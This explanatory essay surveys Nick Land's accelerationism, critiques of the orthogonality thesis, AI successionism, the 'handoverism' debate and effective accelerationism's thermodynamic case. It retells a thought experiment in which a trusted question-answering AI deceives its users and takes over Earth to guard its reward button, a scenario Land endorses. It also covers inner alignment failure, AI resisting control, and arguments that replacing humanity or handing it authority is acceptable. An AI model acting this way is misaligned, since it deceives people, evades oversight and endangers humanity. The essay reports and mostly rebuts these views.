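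Land's most careful recent defender is a LessWrong writer who posts as lumpenspace. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), lumpenspace cites the Large Hadron Collider and space rockets to argue that an old urge to explore the next valley has grown into an urge to map the universe. This describes some physicists fairly, but lumpenspace admits that humans also built Las Vegas. Human history shows that goals can change as minds become more capable, but not that they all change in one direction.

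### Possible minds and likely minds

Even if competition favours minds that love intelligence, this wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because minds with other goals could still be possible. One LessWrong critic of lumpenspace said the thesis is about what somebody with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. The critic thought it obvious that competition makes some goals more likely than others.

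In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace concedes that paperclip maximisers are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. The remaining dispute is about what people should expect from the AI systems they actually build.

The orthogonality thesis gives little help in deciding whether a superintelligence would keep the goals humans give it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three claims that people concerned about AI tend to conflate: that a hostile superintelligence is possible, that there is a substantial chance of one, and that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so a friendly superintelligence is extremely unlikely. The weak form of the thesis supports only the first claim. Yet in a small online poll about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people answered that intelligence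 and final goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one.

Land therefore has a legitimate complaint about how some people use the thesis. The thesis rules out the argument that a superintelligence would have good goals because it was intelligent, but showing that disaster is likely also requires evidence about which goals training produces.

*Orthogonality is expensive*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a further objection to the strong form. It argues that a system able to serve any goal equally well would need impractically large resources, because a more specialised system can save effort on recurring patterns. If so, engineers will build machines whose abilities and goals are partly mixed. But this applies equally to a machine specialised in making paperclips and one specialised in making itself more intelligent.

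### What competition would remove

An earlier LessWrong post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, argues that making paperclips uses resources an AI could otherwise put into surviving and spreading, so an AI that made none would in time displace those that did. The post compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because the pencil may stay up for a long while but will eventually fall and never right itself.

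Simple arithmetic shows how strong this argument is. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources and, in each round, double whatever they reinvest. One reinvests everything, and the other first spends a fixed share on its goal. The table gives the second AI's resources as a percentage of the first's.

| What the paperclip AI spends each round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
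|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on making paperclips | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 0.01% on keeping its goal intact | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Nothing until the competition is over | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An AI that makes paperclips from the start soon loses to a rival that spends everything on growth. But a clever one would foresee this and put off making paperclips so that it could also spend everything on growth, and competition would then favor neither. Omohundro's drives imply this kind of patience, because resources gathered now can make more paperclips later.

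*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* acknowledges this objection but argues that patience has drawbacks too. As the AI's understanding of physics improved, it would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip, and it would have to reject changes to its motives that might make it more effective. A rival that wanted only power or intelligence would avoid this effort.

Nobody has measured how much keeping its goal would hold back the paperclip AI. If it fell behind its rival by 0.01 per cent each round, it would take about 46,000 rounds to shrink to 1 per cent of the rival's size. The share of its resources spent on keeping the goal might also fall as it grows, because a bigger machine doesn't need more memory to store the definition of a paperclip. Land's argument works only if the goal keeps holding the AI back enough, and the competition lasts long enough, for the difference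 to matter.

His argument also assumes that intelligence determines what wins. A commenter on the essay noted that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggested that swarms of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might beat a few brilliant ones. In reply, lumpenspace said that ants aren't competing with people for control of the universe, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. That may be true of ants, but bacteria have kept evolving resistance to antibiotics for as long as doctors have used them.

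Unlike Land, lumpenspace lists evidence that would count against the theory. The theory would be weaker if AI systems rewrote themselves and still kept their original goals, or if AIs with narrow, rigid targets regularly beat AIs trying to become more intelligent.

### One winner, or a gardener

Competition can also end. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a single power that makes the world's most important decisions and can prevent any challenge to itself. A paperclip maximiser that became a singleton would have no rivals, so making paperclips would no longer put it at risk of losing to them. It would only have to win once, and it might do so long before the small disadvantage of pursuing paperclips made any difference.

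*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the strongest objection to the selection argument. It replies that a singleton would always have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own copies, all of which takes intelligence. But this shows only that the singleton would keep needing intelligence. It could need intelligence without valuing it above its other goals, just as a guard can need to stay awake to protect a bank's money without valuing wakefulness more than the money.

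A better defence of Land is that competition could continue inside the winning superintelligence. Taylor imagines a mind made of several parts, one of which scores possible futures by a simple rule, such as the number of paperclips. If the other parts get smarter while the scoring part doesn't, they might develop drives of their own and find ways around it, much as people get around the urges evolution gave them. Alignment researchers already worry about this problem, which they call an inner alignment failure. It is a good reason to doubt that a crude goal would survive, though the parts that took over could pursue almost any goal.

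In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted much of what Land wrote about competition but concluded that somebody should stop it. Alexander uses Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, as a name for competition that forces everyone to give up what they value.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the pollution wipes out all the profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and if they all do, nobody earns anything.

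Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and cooperation have protected human values so far, and that technology will weaken some of these protections. His solution is a Gardener, his name for a superintelligence that cares about human values and is powerful enough to end the competition. The Gardener would be a singleton, like a paperclip maximizer, but with a better goal.

Land would regard the Gardener as another slave to a goal imposed from outside, and no more stable than the paperclip maximiser. He is right that the same objection applies to both, because if no superintelligence can keep a goal that people gave it, nobody can build either one. Alexander's hope for a Gardener therefore depends on the orthogonality thesis as much as his fear of a paperclip maximiser does.

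### Between a right angle and a diagonal

Taylor thinks both Bostrom and Land are wrong. Land calls his position diagonal because he thinks goals converge as intelligence grows. In Taylor's view, greater intelligence changes an agent's values but doesn't lead every agent to the same ones. She calls this the obliqueness thesis because the line on the graph would slant somewhere between Bostrom's right angle and Land's diagonal.

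One of her arguments is that nobody can tell from an agent's behaviour exactly where its beliefs end and its values begin. Decision theorists often describe an agent as choosing the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

where P(w) is the probability the agent gives to a state of the world w, and U(a, w) is how much it values the result of doing a in that state. The sum runs over all the states.

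For example, Ann thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to her if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, compared with leaving it at home. The total is 8 × ¼ − 2 × ¾ = 0.5, so she takes it. Bob thinks the chance is 1 in 2 and values carrying an umbrella at 4 if it rains and −3 if it doesn't. His total is 4 × ½ − 3 × ½ = 0.5, so he takes one too. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell whether someone cares more about staying dry or thinks rain is more likely. Taylor argues that intelligence is unlikely to leave values unchanged, because it changes beliefs, and a change in beliefs can affect choices in the same way as a change in values.

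Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments, and it has a gap. An observer may be unable to separate a machine's beliefs from its values even if the machine stores them separately. Traditional chess programs, for example, have one part that scores positions and another that searches through moves. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will pick losing moves. Modern AI systems fit Taylor's argument better, because developers train them as a whole and don't write the goals into a separate part.

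Her argument about concepts is stronger. An agent has to express its goals in terms of what it thinks exists, and learning can change its view of what exists. One LessWrong commenter observed that physics students don't change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that people who stop believing in God often do change their goals. A superintelligence built to make paperclips might have to decide whether a simulated paperclip counts, and its original goal might not settle the question. But it could answer in many ways, and most of them would be no better for people than the goal of making ordinary paperclips.

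Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees away from Land's diagonal, but admits that she isn't sure what question she is answering with that number. Her arguments make a clean separation between intelligence and goals hard to believe, but they don't show that the true position is so close to Land's.

### The same forecast with different advice

Land and Yudkowsky agree on much of what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do. Both expect it to improve itself, gather resources and resist control, and neither expects human values to survive by default. Taylor goes further and argues that even a friendly AI would at first behave like a paperclip maximiser. Both would turn much of the Earth into computers, collect more of the sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. They would differ only in how they used these resources, perhaps millions of years later, which she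 calls a dispute over "luxury consumerism".

People alive when a superintelligence emerged would care a great deal whether it was a friendly AI or a paperclip maximiser. Taylor suggests that a friendly AI might scan people into a simulation before taking their bodies apart. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to do this.

Land's reaction to another thought experiment shows where he disagrees with the safety researchers. In the experiment, an AI answers questions, and its only goal is to have somebody press its reward button. It gives useful answers until people trust it completely. Then, when they ask it to cure a rare disease, it designs a virus that is actually a tiny machine and uses it to convert the Earth into equipment for pressing and guarding the button. Researchers told this story as a warning, but Land sided with the AI. His only objection was that it should forget the button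 and make itself more intelligent.

Land doesn't accept human extinction as an objection to his theory, because a forecast can be both terrible and true. Yudkowsky would agree, since he presents the orthogonality thesis as a description and doesn't endorse an AI that fills the world with paperclips. But the truth of a forecast isn't a reason to help bring it about. For that, Land also needs to claim that a world of ever greater intelligence would be worth having without people in it.

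A commenter on LessWrong asked Taylor whether alignment was as important as ever if superintelligences could still end up with different values. She said no, because people would have less influence over the result than they had hoped, and what they could influence would no longer look much like their present values. She doesn't treat aligning a superintelligence as a priority, and she opposes further AI regulation at the margin.

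Less influence can still matter a lot when the stakes are this high, and the commenter preferred to keep options open, perhaps by pausing AI development. Even lumpenspace writes that the argument in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* is no "excuse to stop reaching for the steering wheel" for anyone who wants a more specifically human future.

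## The view that machines should succeed humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Land's forecast that the machines will win doesn't show that this outcome would be acceptable or good, so a successionist also needs a moral argument.

People often confuse four claims: that machines will inevitably replace humanity, that this replacement is permissible, that it is good if the successors are conscious or flourishing, and that humans should survive but hand some decisions to AI. Only the claims that replacement is permissible or good are successionist. The claim that it is inevitable is just a forecast, and people who want to hand decisions to AI usually want this for humanity's sake.

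### Who holds which claim

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 about a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this belief because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. Ball despises the belief. He thinks that if people who held it five or ten years ago had known what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

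Land also thinks replacement is inevitable, but he takes the machines' side.

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn from rewards, gave a four-step argument that machines will inevitably succeed humanity in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The last step is the weakest, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries.

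Sutton also thinks replacement is permissible. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans." He compares AIs to children, and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, and Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But someone can think human DNA isn't sacred and still object to killing eight billion people. The comparison with children doesn't support his view either, because parents who expect their children to outlive them haven't agreed to be killed by them.

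Michael Druggan, who used to work at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is more guarded in an exchange reproduced in *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*. In his ideal future, people live peacefully alongside superintelligence. He doesn't think extinction is good in itself, but considers superintelligence valuable enough to be "a risk worth taking". When someone told him they would prefer their child to live, he called that selfish.

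Others accept only certain successors. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks AI development should aim to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes Faggella's central idea, "potentia", as something like the spark of life, which people have a duty to pass to a superior species before stepping aside. Faggella's podcast episode *Martin Rees*, an interview with the British astronomer, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

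Faggella wants only certain kinds of successor, and he has called for international governance of AI. His January 2026 conversation with the writer Robert Wright (NonZero Newsletter, 2026) included a segment on succession scenarios to avoid. A successionist can therefore want AI development to go slowly.

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, wants this succession to happen quickly. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and a colleague declare "no particular allegiance" to biology as the basis of life and intelligence. They think intelligence must move into non-biological bodies to reach the stars, and they want people to work on this directly. They attribute this post-humanism only to "parts of e/acc", including Verdon. Informal polls in 2023 suggested that perhaps 15 per cent of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles would accept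 human extinction.

### An idea older than accelerationism

Most of these people didn't need accelerationism to become successionists. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told the BBC in 1964 that machines would be the most intelligent inhabitants of the future world, and said in 1978 that humanity was "creating our successors", according to Orange Pill Wiki's *Mechanical Evolution and Our Successors*.

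Hans Moravec developed this view in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He also imagined a robot surgeon copying a brain into a computer piece by piece, so that people could join their successors. In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Thelot names Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as sources of the dream that technology will free the mind from the body. Land was using Moravec's ideas by 1993, so in this case accelerationism borrowed from robotics.

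Google co-founder Larry Page has no known connection with accelerationist philosophy. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, citing the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, reports that Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark writes that Page called Musk a "speciesist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior to carbon-based life. Musk has told the same story and cited the quarrel as a reason for co-founding OpenAI later that year. Page's side of the quarrel is known only from other people's accounts.

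Musk now sounds closer to Page. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That is a natural reading, though Musk didn't say what should happen to people afterwards.

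### The argument from evolution

Verdon and his colleague argue that if every species before humans had feared "evolutionary forks from itself", human intelligence and civilisation would never have emerged. They reason that since people are glad their ancestors didn't prevent them from existing, they shouldn't prevent their own successors from existing.

But no ancestor faced this choice. *Homo erectus* lost nothing by having slightly different children, since each generation still had children and lived out its usual lifespan. An AI that took over within a few decades would replace people who were still alive and had plans for their own lives. The Neanderthals are a closer parallel, since modern humans largely displaced them, but it would be strange to expect Neanderthal parents to welcome that.

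The argument would also justify absurd conclusions. Humans exist because an asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago and allowed mammals to spread, yet nobody thinks astronomers should ignore the next asteroid because something better than humans might evolve afterwards.

Verdon also appeals to thermodynamics, which he thinks favours civilisations that use more energy. The philosopher Émile Torres objects in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that Verdon treats what is the case as what ought to be. The argument from ancestors is a little stronger because it starts from a value judgement, that human existence is good. But whoever survives can look back on history and approve of it. The same reasoning would justify a paperclip maximiser replacing humanity, so it gives no reason to prefer a good successor to a worthless one.

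Many of Verdon's opponents don't want to keep humanity in "a static equilibrium", which the *Notes* present as the alternative. Torres quotes Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, who thinks that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander most of its potential. Bostrom has written that permanently ruling out radical changes to human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. They want people to survive long enough to choose the changes carefully.

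### The argument from impartial value

A better argument for succession doesn't depend on history:

1. Well-being matters equally, whatever species has it and whatever material that species is made of.
2. Digital minds may be capable of well-being, and there could be far more of them than people, because computers can copy them and run them where people can't live.
3. A future with more well-being is better.
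4. A future full of flourishing machines could therefore be better than a human one, even with no people in it.

Page's word "speciesist" comes from a similar argument in animal ethics. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. They thought ignoring an animal's pain because of its species was as arbitrary as ignoring a person's pain because of their race.

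If the value of a future is the sum of the well-being in it, then

V = Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the well-being of mind i. Give each of eight billion people a well-being of 1, and V is 8 billion. With 800 billion digital minds at the same level instead, V is 800 billion. But a future containing both is worth 808 billion, so the same sum favours keeping the people.

The argument that it is wrong to disregard a mind because it is made of silicon gives people a reason to welcome digital minds, but it favours replacing humans only if the two can't live together. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so machines could leave the whole planet to humans and still have nearly all of the sun's energy. The same argument requires machines not to disregard humans for being made of carbon.

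A successionist could answer that humans might use their power to prevent digital minds from ever existing. This objection is more serious, but it is about who should be in charge, and addressing it doesn't require anyone to die.

A better outcome wouldn't by itself give anyone the right to impose it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports overhearing people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. She asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into gentler plans, in which people survive under an AI's rule. The question is much harder to answer if people don't survive. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited scientists, told Jacobin that Page and Sutton wanted to play "dice with humanity's future" and that efforts of this kind should be a crime.

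Extinction would leave people no way to respond to a change they hadn't consented to. A successionist might reply that nobody asked weavers to consent to the power loom either. That was often a real injustice, but weavers could still protest, find other work and vote for different laws later.

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres points out that many people who want posthumans to take over reject AI successionism because they want to become the posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres thinks the term "AI successionism" hides how widespread the wish to replace our species is. But there is an important moral difference between uploading yourself and replacing other people, because you can consent only for yourself.

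### Successors with no inner life

The impartial argument fails if the successors feel nothing, because every w in the sum would then be zero, however many machines there were and whatever they built. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if machine intelligence without consciousness replaces biological intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called a technologically magnificent world with nobody there to enjoy it "a Disneyland without children".

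Verdon and his colleague reply that "zombie" intelligences are no cause for worry, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They think consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, as water turns to steam at a certain temperature. They give no evidence for this beyond their general theory of evolution and energy.

Consciousness probably helped animals survive, since it would otherwise be hard to explain why it evolved. But machines may be able to do what brains do without it. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and chess programs beat world champions without, as far as anyone knows, wanting to win.

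Competition also selects for what a system does, so it wouldn't favor a conscious machine over a zombie that could do all the same things. Verdon's reply therefore works only if consciousness provides some ability that no unconscious machine could match, and he doesn't say what that ability is. Even if he is right, the zombies might lose only after they had replaced humanity. And conscious successors might be miserable, since pain is useful too.

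Scott Alexander wants more than consciousness from AIs that would succeed humanity. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, on Astral Codex Ten, he writes that he would be more willing to accept them if they were clearly distinct individuals, but he doubts that many GPTs working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind. He also considers whether AIs would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that even a paperclip maximiser would study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips, but it would have no such reason to make music.

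### How many people accept replacement

No survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether they would accept humanity's replacement by machines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked 2,778 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. These estimates don't show whether respondents would welcome or dread that outcome.

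Futurism reports that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks few people believe humans should get out of AI's way, but that these people hold "stations of great influence". Teslo has also met people with this view, but she says most people, even in San Francisco's AI circles, want humanity to survive.

### The dispute over handing power to AI

Many people who want humanity to survive would still let AI run the world. Critics call this view handoverism. Alexander, who had earlier hoped for a superintelligent Gardener, defended a version of it in 2026. According to Teslo, Alexander would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people were sure it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts they could ever be sure.

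AI handoverism has more support than successionism among accelerationism's opponents. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) calls it mainstream in effective altruism and cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it.

Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November 2026, that the idea was common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to driverless cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the statistics show that the cars are safer.

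This comparison leaves out the passenger, who still chooses where to go. Crash statistics can settle which driver is better because nearly everyone wants fewer crashes. A government also has to decide what to aim for, and people disagree about that.

Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 Amodei said that where lives and safety are at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in people. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

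Rival executives had been criticising the idea of a handover to AI without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

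Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei too used the words "a terrible idea" about letting AI govern. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, on which his view was "mixed". He also thought society might need to limit how far AI builds its own successors without human supervision.

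Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Mills quotes his complaint that they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks concern particular tasks and fit his distinction. The essay is harder to reconcile with that distinction, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he had offered that economy only as a possibility. Williams doesn't believe the denial, partly because other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does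 believe it. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record and thinks Axios described Amodei's position uncharitably.

Mowshowitz is more worried that none of the companies has a good alternative to handover. He thinks every alternative is worse except not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. But this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

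An OpenAI employee who posts as roon doubts that opposing a handover to machines in principle will achieve much. He thinks the organisations that succeed are the ones that bet on AI, and that they end up handing more control to it, whatever their original goals. Land made a similar argument about capital, and in both versions people can lose control without anyone deciding that they should.

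## The effective accelerationist argument from physics and markets

Land and roon describe a process that takes control away from people whether or not anyone wants it to. Effective accelerationists describe much the same process, but they add that people should help it along because the laws of physics favour it. Guillaume Verdon and his colleague made this argument in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement's founding text. It is a list of short points, and the reasoning runs roughly like this:

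1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of the energy and turns it into entropy, mostly as waste heat. The universe "exponentially favors" futures where this happens. The physicist Jeremy England calls the process dissipative adaptation.
2. Life began this way. More copies of a living thing use up more energy, which is why life copies itself, and evolution is a special case of the same principle.
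3. Intelligence does the same job faster than evolution, because it lets a living thing spot new resources within its own lifetime.
4. People form companies and states, which compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to those that are useful to civilisation, so it is a form of intelligence too. (A footnote credits Land with this idea.)
5. Physics is therefore biased towards futures with larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy.
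6. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

### A film and the same film backwards

England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to know how lifelike order could arise in nonliving matter. Heat jostles particles at random, and an outside energy source, such as light, can also push them. An arrangement of particles that happens to absorb a lot of energy can get over a barrier that random jostling would rarely clear. If it then gives off that energy as heat, it no longer has the energy to go back. Changes like this build up, and the matter can end up looking designed for its energy source.

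The mathematics starts from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

P(forward) is the probability that a system follows a particular path, and P(reverse) is the probability that it follows the same path backwards when whatever drives it also runs backwards. Q is the heat released on the forward path, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The quantity kT is roughly the energy of one random thermal jolt.

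If a process releases 10 kT of heat, the forward path is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times more likely than its reverse. The LessWrong post *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation* explains this with a billiard table. Without friction, a film of the balls would look equally plausible played forwards or backwards. Friction slows the balls and warms the cloth, so the reversed motion could occur only if the cloth's atoms all happened to kick the balls at the right moment.

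England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied this reasoning to living things. In the version he published a year later, the result is

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

where Δs is the entropy produced in making one copy (in units of k), g is the rate at which each individual copies itself, and δ is the rate at which each one falls back into the materials it came from. Something that copies itself quickly and rarely falls apart must therefore produce a lot of entropy.

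One of England's examples is an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years. Its half-life is about 35,000 times its doubling time, which means that copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The actual reaction releases about 10. DNA has a half-life of some 30 million years, so to copy itself as fast by the same reaction, it would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than the reaction can supply. England also estimated that an *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat for a cell that grows as fast and lasts as long.

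England's result sets a minimum on the heat a replicator must dissipate to grow fast and last long, but dissipating more doesn't guarantee either. A kettle, for example, dissipates far more heat than a bacterium but doesn't replicate. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), which rederives the result by a different route, states that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster.

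In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) disputes even the minimum. He accepts England's general method but thinks the usual reading of the bound is impossible. Suppose a molecule copies itself by turning food into a second molecule like itself. The exact reverse needs two of the molecules to meet, so its rate grows with the square of the population, and no fixed decay rate per molecule can describe it. Real bacteria die and break down into waste rather than turning back into their food. This is a separate process from copying, and Kolchinsky argues that no universal law connects the two rates. If he is right, we can infer even less from physics about which replicators will spread than England first thought.

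### Why this does not rank rival futures

Verdon's argument requires comparing different futures, such as one with a vast machine civilisation and one without, but the Crooks relation compares a path only with its own reversal. Someone who falls off a cliff is far more likely to fall down than up, but that doesn't make falling more likely than staying on the cliff. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, makes the same point about dissipative adaptation and credits it to an anonymous referee. A path that absorbs energy is more likely than its own reversal, but it may still be less likely than a completely different path from the same starting point.

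England did try to compare rival futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, took two possible outcomes, which can be called A and B, and divided one Crooks-type relation by the other. The logarithm of the ratio P(A)/P(B) then depends on four differences between A and B:

- how many microscopic arrangements each outcome includes, since there are more ways to be disordered
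- how likely each outcome is to revert to the starting point in the same time, which reflects the barriers on the way
- how much heat the system releases on average on the way to each outcome
- how much that heat varies from one occasion to the next, which counts against an outcome

If everything else is equal, the outcome that reliably dissipates more heat is more likely. This result is valid and is the closest to what Verdon needs, but everything else is seldom equal. Suppose that the system releases 10 kT more heat on the way to A than on the way to B, which alone would make A 22,000 times more likely. Suppose also that A lies behind a higher barrier, so that it is 3.3 million times less likely than B to revert. The barrier reduces the chance of reaching A by the same factor, so B is about 150 times more likely overall.

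Perunov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a particle that sits between two equal barriers and can hop left or right. When an outside force makes the left barrier rise and fall, the particle hops left more often and releases heat when it does. To isolate the effect, they had to choose energies that made a return from either side equally likely, which nobody can do for the history of a planet.

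They also gave two reasons to doubt that their equation "could be at all useful". Calculating the chance of a reversal requires complete knowledge of how the system behaves, and anyone with that knowledge could simulate the system instead. The averages also depend heavily on events too rare to measure. They avoided the second problem by counting only likely paths, but the first remained. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds no mistake in the derivation but concludes that, for anything as complicated as a planet, someone would still have to work out the chemistry in detail.

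In BBC Science Focus' *the origin of life*, England gives an example of an outcome that Verdon's summary leaves out. An opera singer's voice makes a glass resonate until it shatters. The glass absorbs a great deal of energy just before it breaks. The shards carry traces of that moment, so in that sense the song has shaped them, but they absorb much less of its energy than the glass did. Marsh reports that England and two colleagues found a similar result in a simulated chemical system. In a 2015 paper quoted in the comments on *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, England wrote that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time". Verdon's fifth step relies on something very like that assumption.

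### Heaters, planets and black holes

Verdon and his colleague also switch from measuring entropy to measuring utility. They begin with matter that turns free energy (energy available to do work) into entropy, and end with civilisations converting free energy "to utility at grander and grander scales". Entropy is a physical quantity, but no thermodynamic equation contains a term for usefulness. A computer designing a cancer drug gives off the same heat as an electric heater if each draws one kilowatt.

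The same problem appears with whole planets. Mercury is much smaller than Earth but closer to the sun, so it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total, yet it has no life. Earth would also turn nearly all its sunlight into heat if it were bare rock, and plants and animals delay this by storing some of the energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* uses these facts to argue that dissipation can't by itself explain why Earth has life and Mercury doesn't. One commenter replied that the post had picked unfavourable systems, and that the theory might still favour complex structures in some smaller region. This is a fair point about the origin of life, but it doesn't support a claim about "the will of the universe", which would have to hold beyond a few well-chosen regions.

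England's theory describes a system that takes in energy from an outside source and releases heat into its surroundings, such as a dish of algae under a lamp. It doesn't describe the universe as a whole, which has no outside energy source as far as anyone knows.

Even if the universe had the goal of producing entropy, civilisation would be a poor way to achieve it. The entropy of ordinary objects is tiny next to that of black holes. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and diverts a black hole to stop it merging with another near an inhabited system. Preventing the merger would avoid more entropy than the civilisation's energy use would produce in many billions of years. Anyone who wanted to maximise entropy should therefore let the merger happen and the inhabitants die. Verdon presumably wouldn't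 let them die, so he must value something besides entropy.

### From "is" to "ought"

Torres's objection that Verdon derives an "ought" from an "is" goes back to Hume. One of the first readers to comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated the same objection by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if the doctor's account of the nitrogen cycle were accurate, it would not be a reason to let her die.

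If physics makes the growth of machine civilisation unavoidable, nobody needs to be told to help it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* remarks that people who fall out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people can resist the process, they have a choice, and they need a reason to choose growth other than its inevitability.

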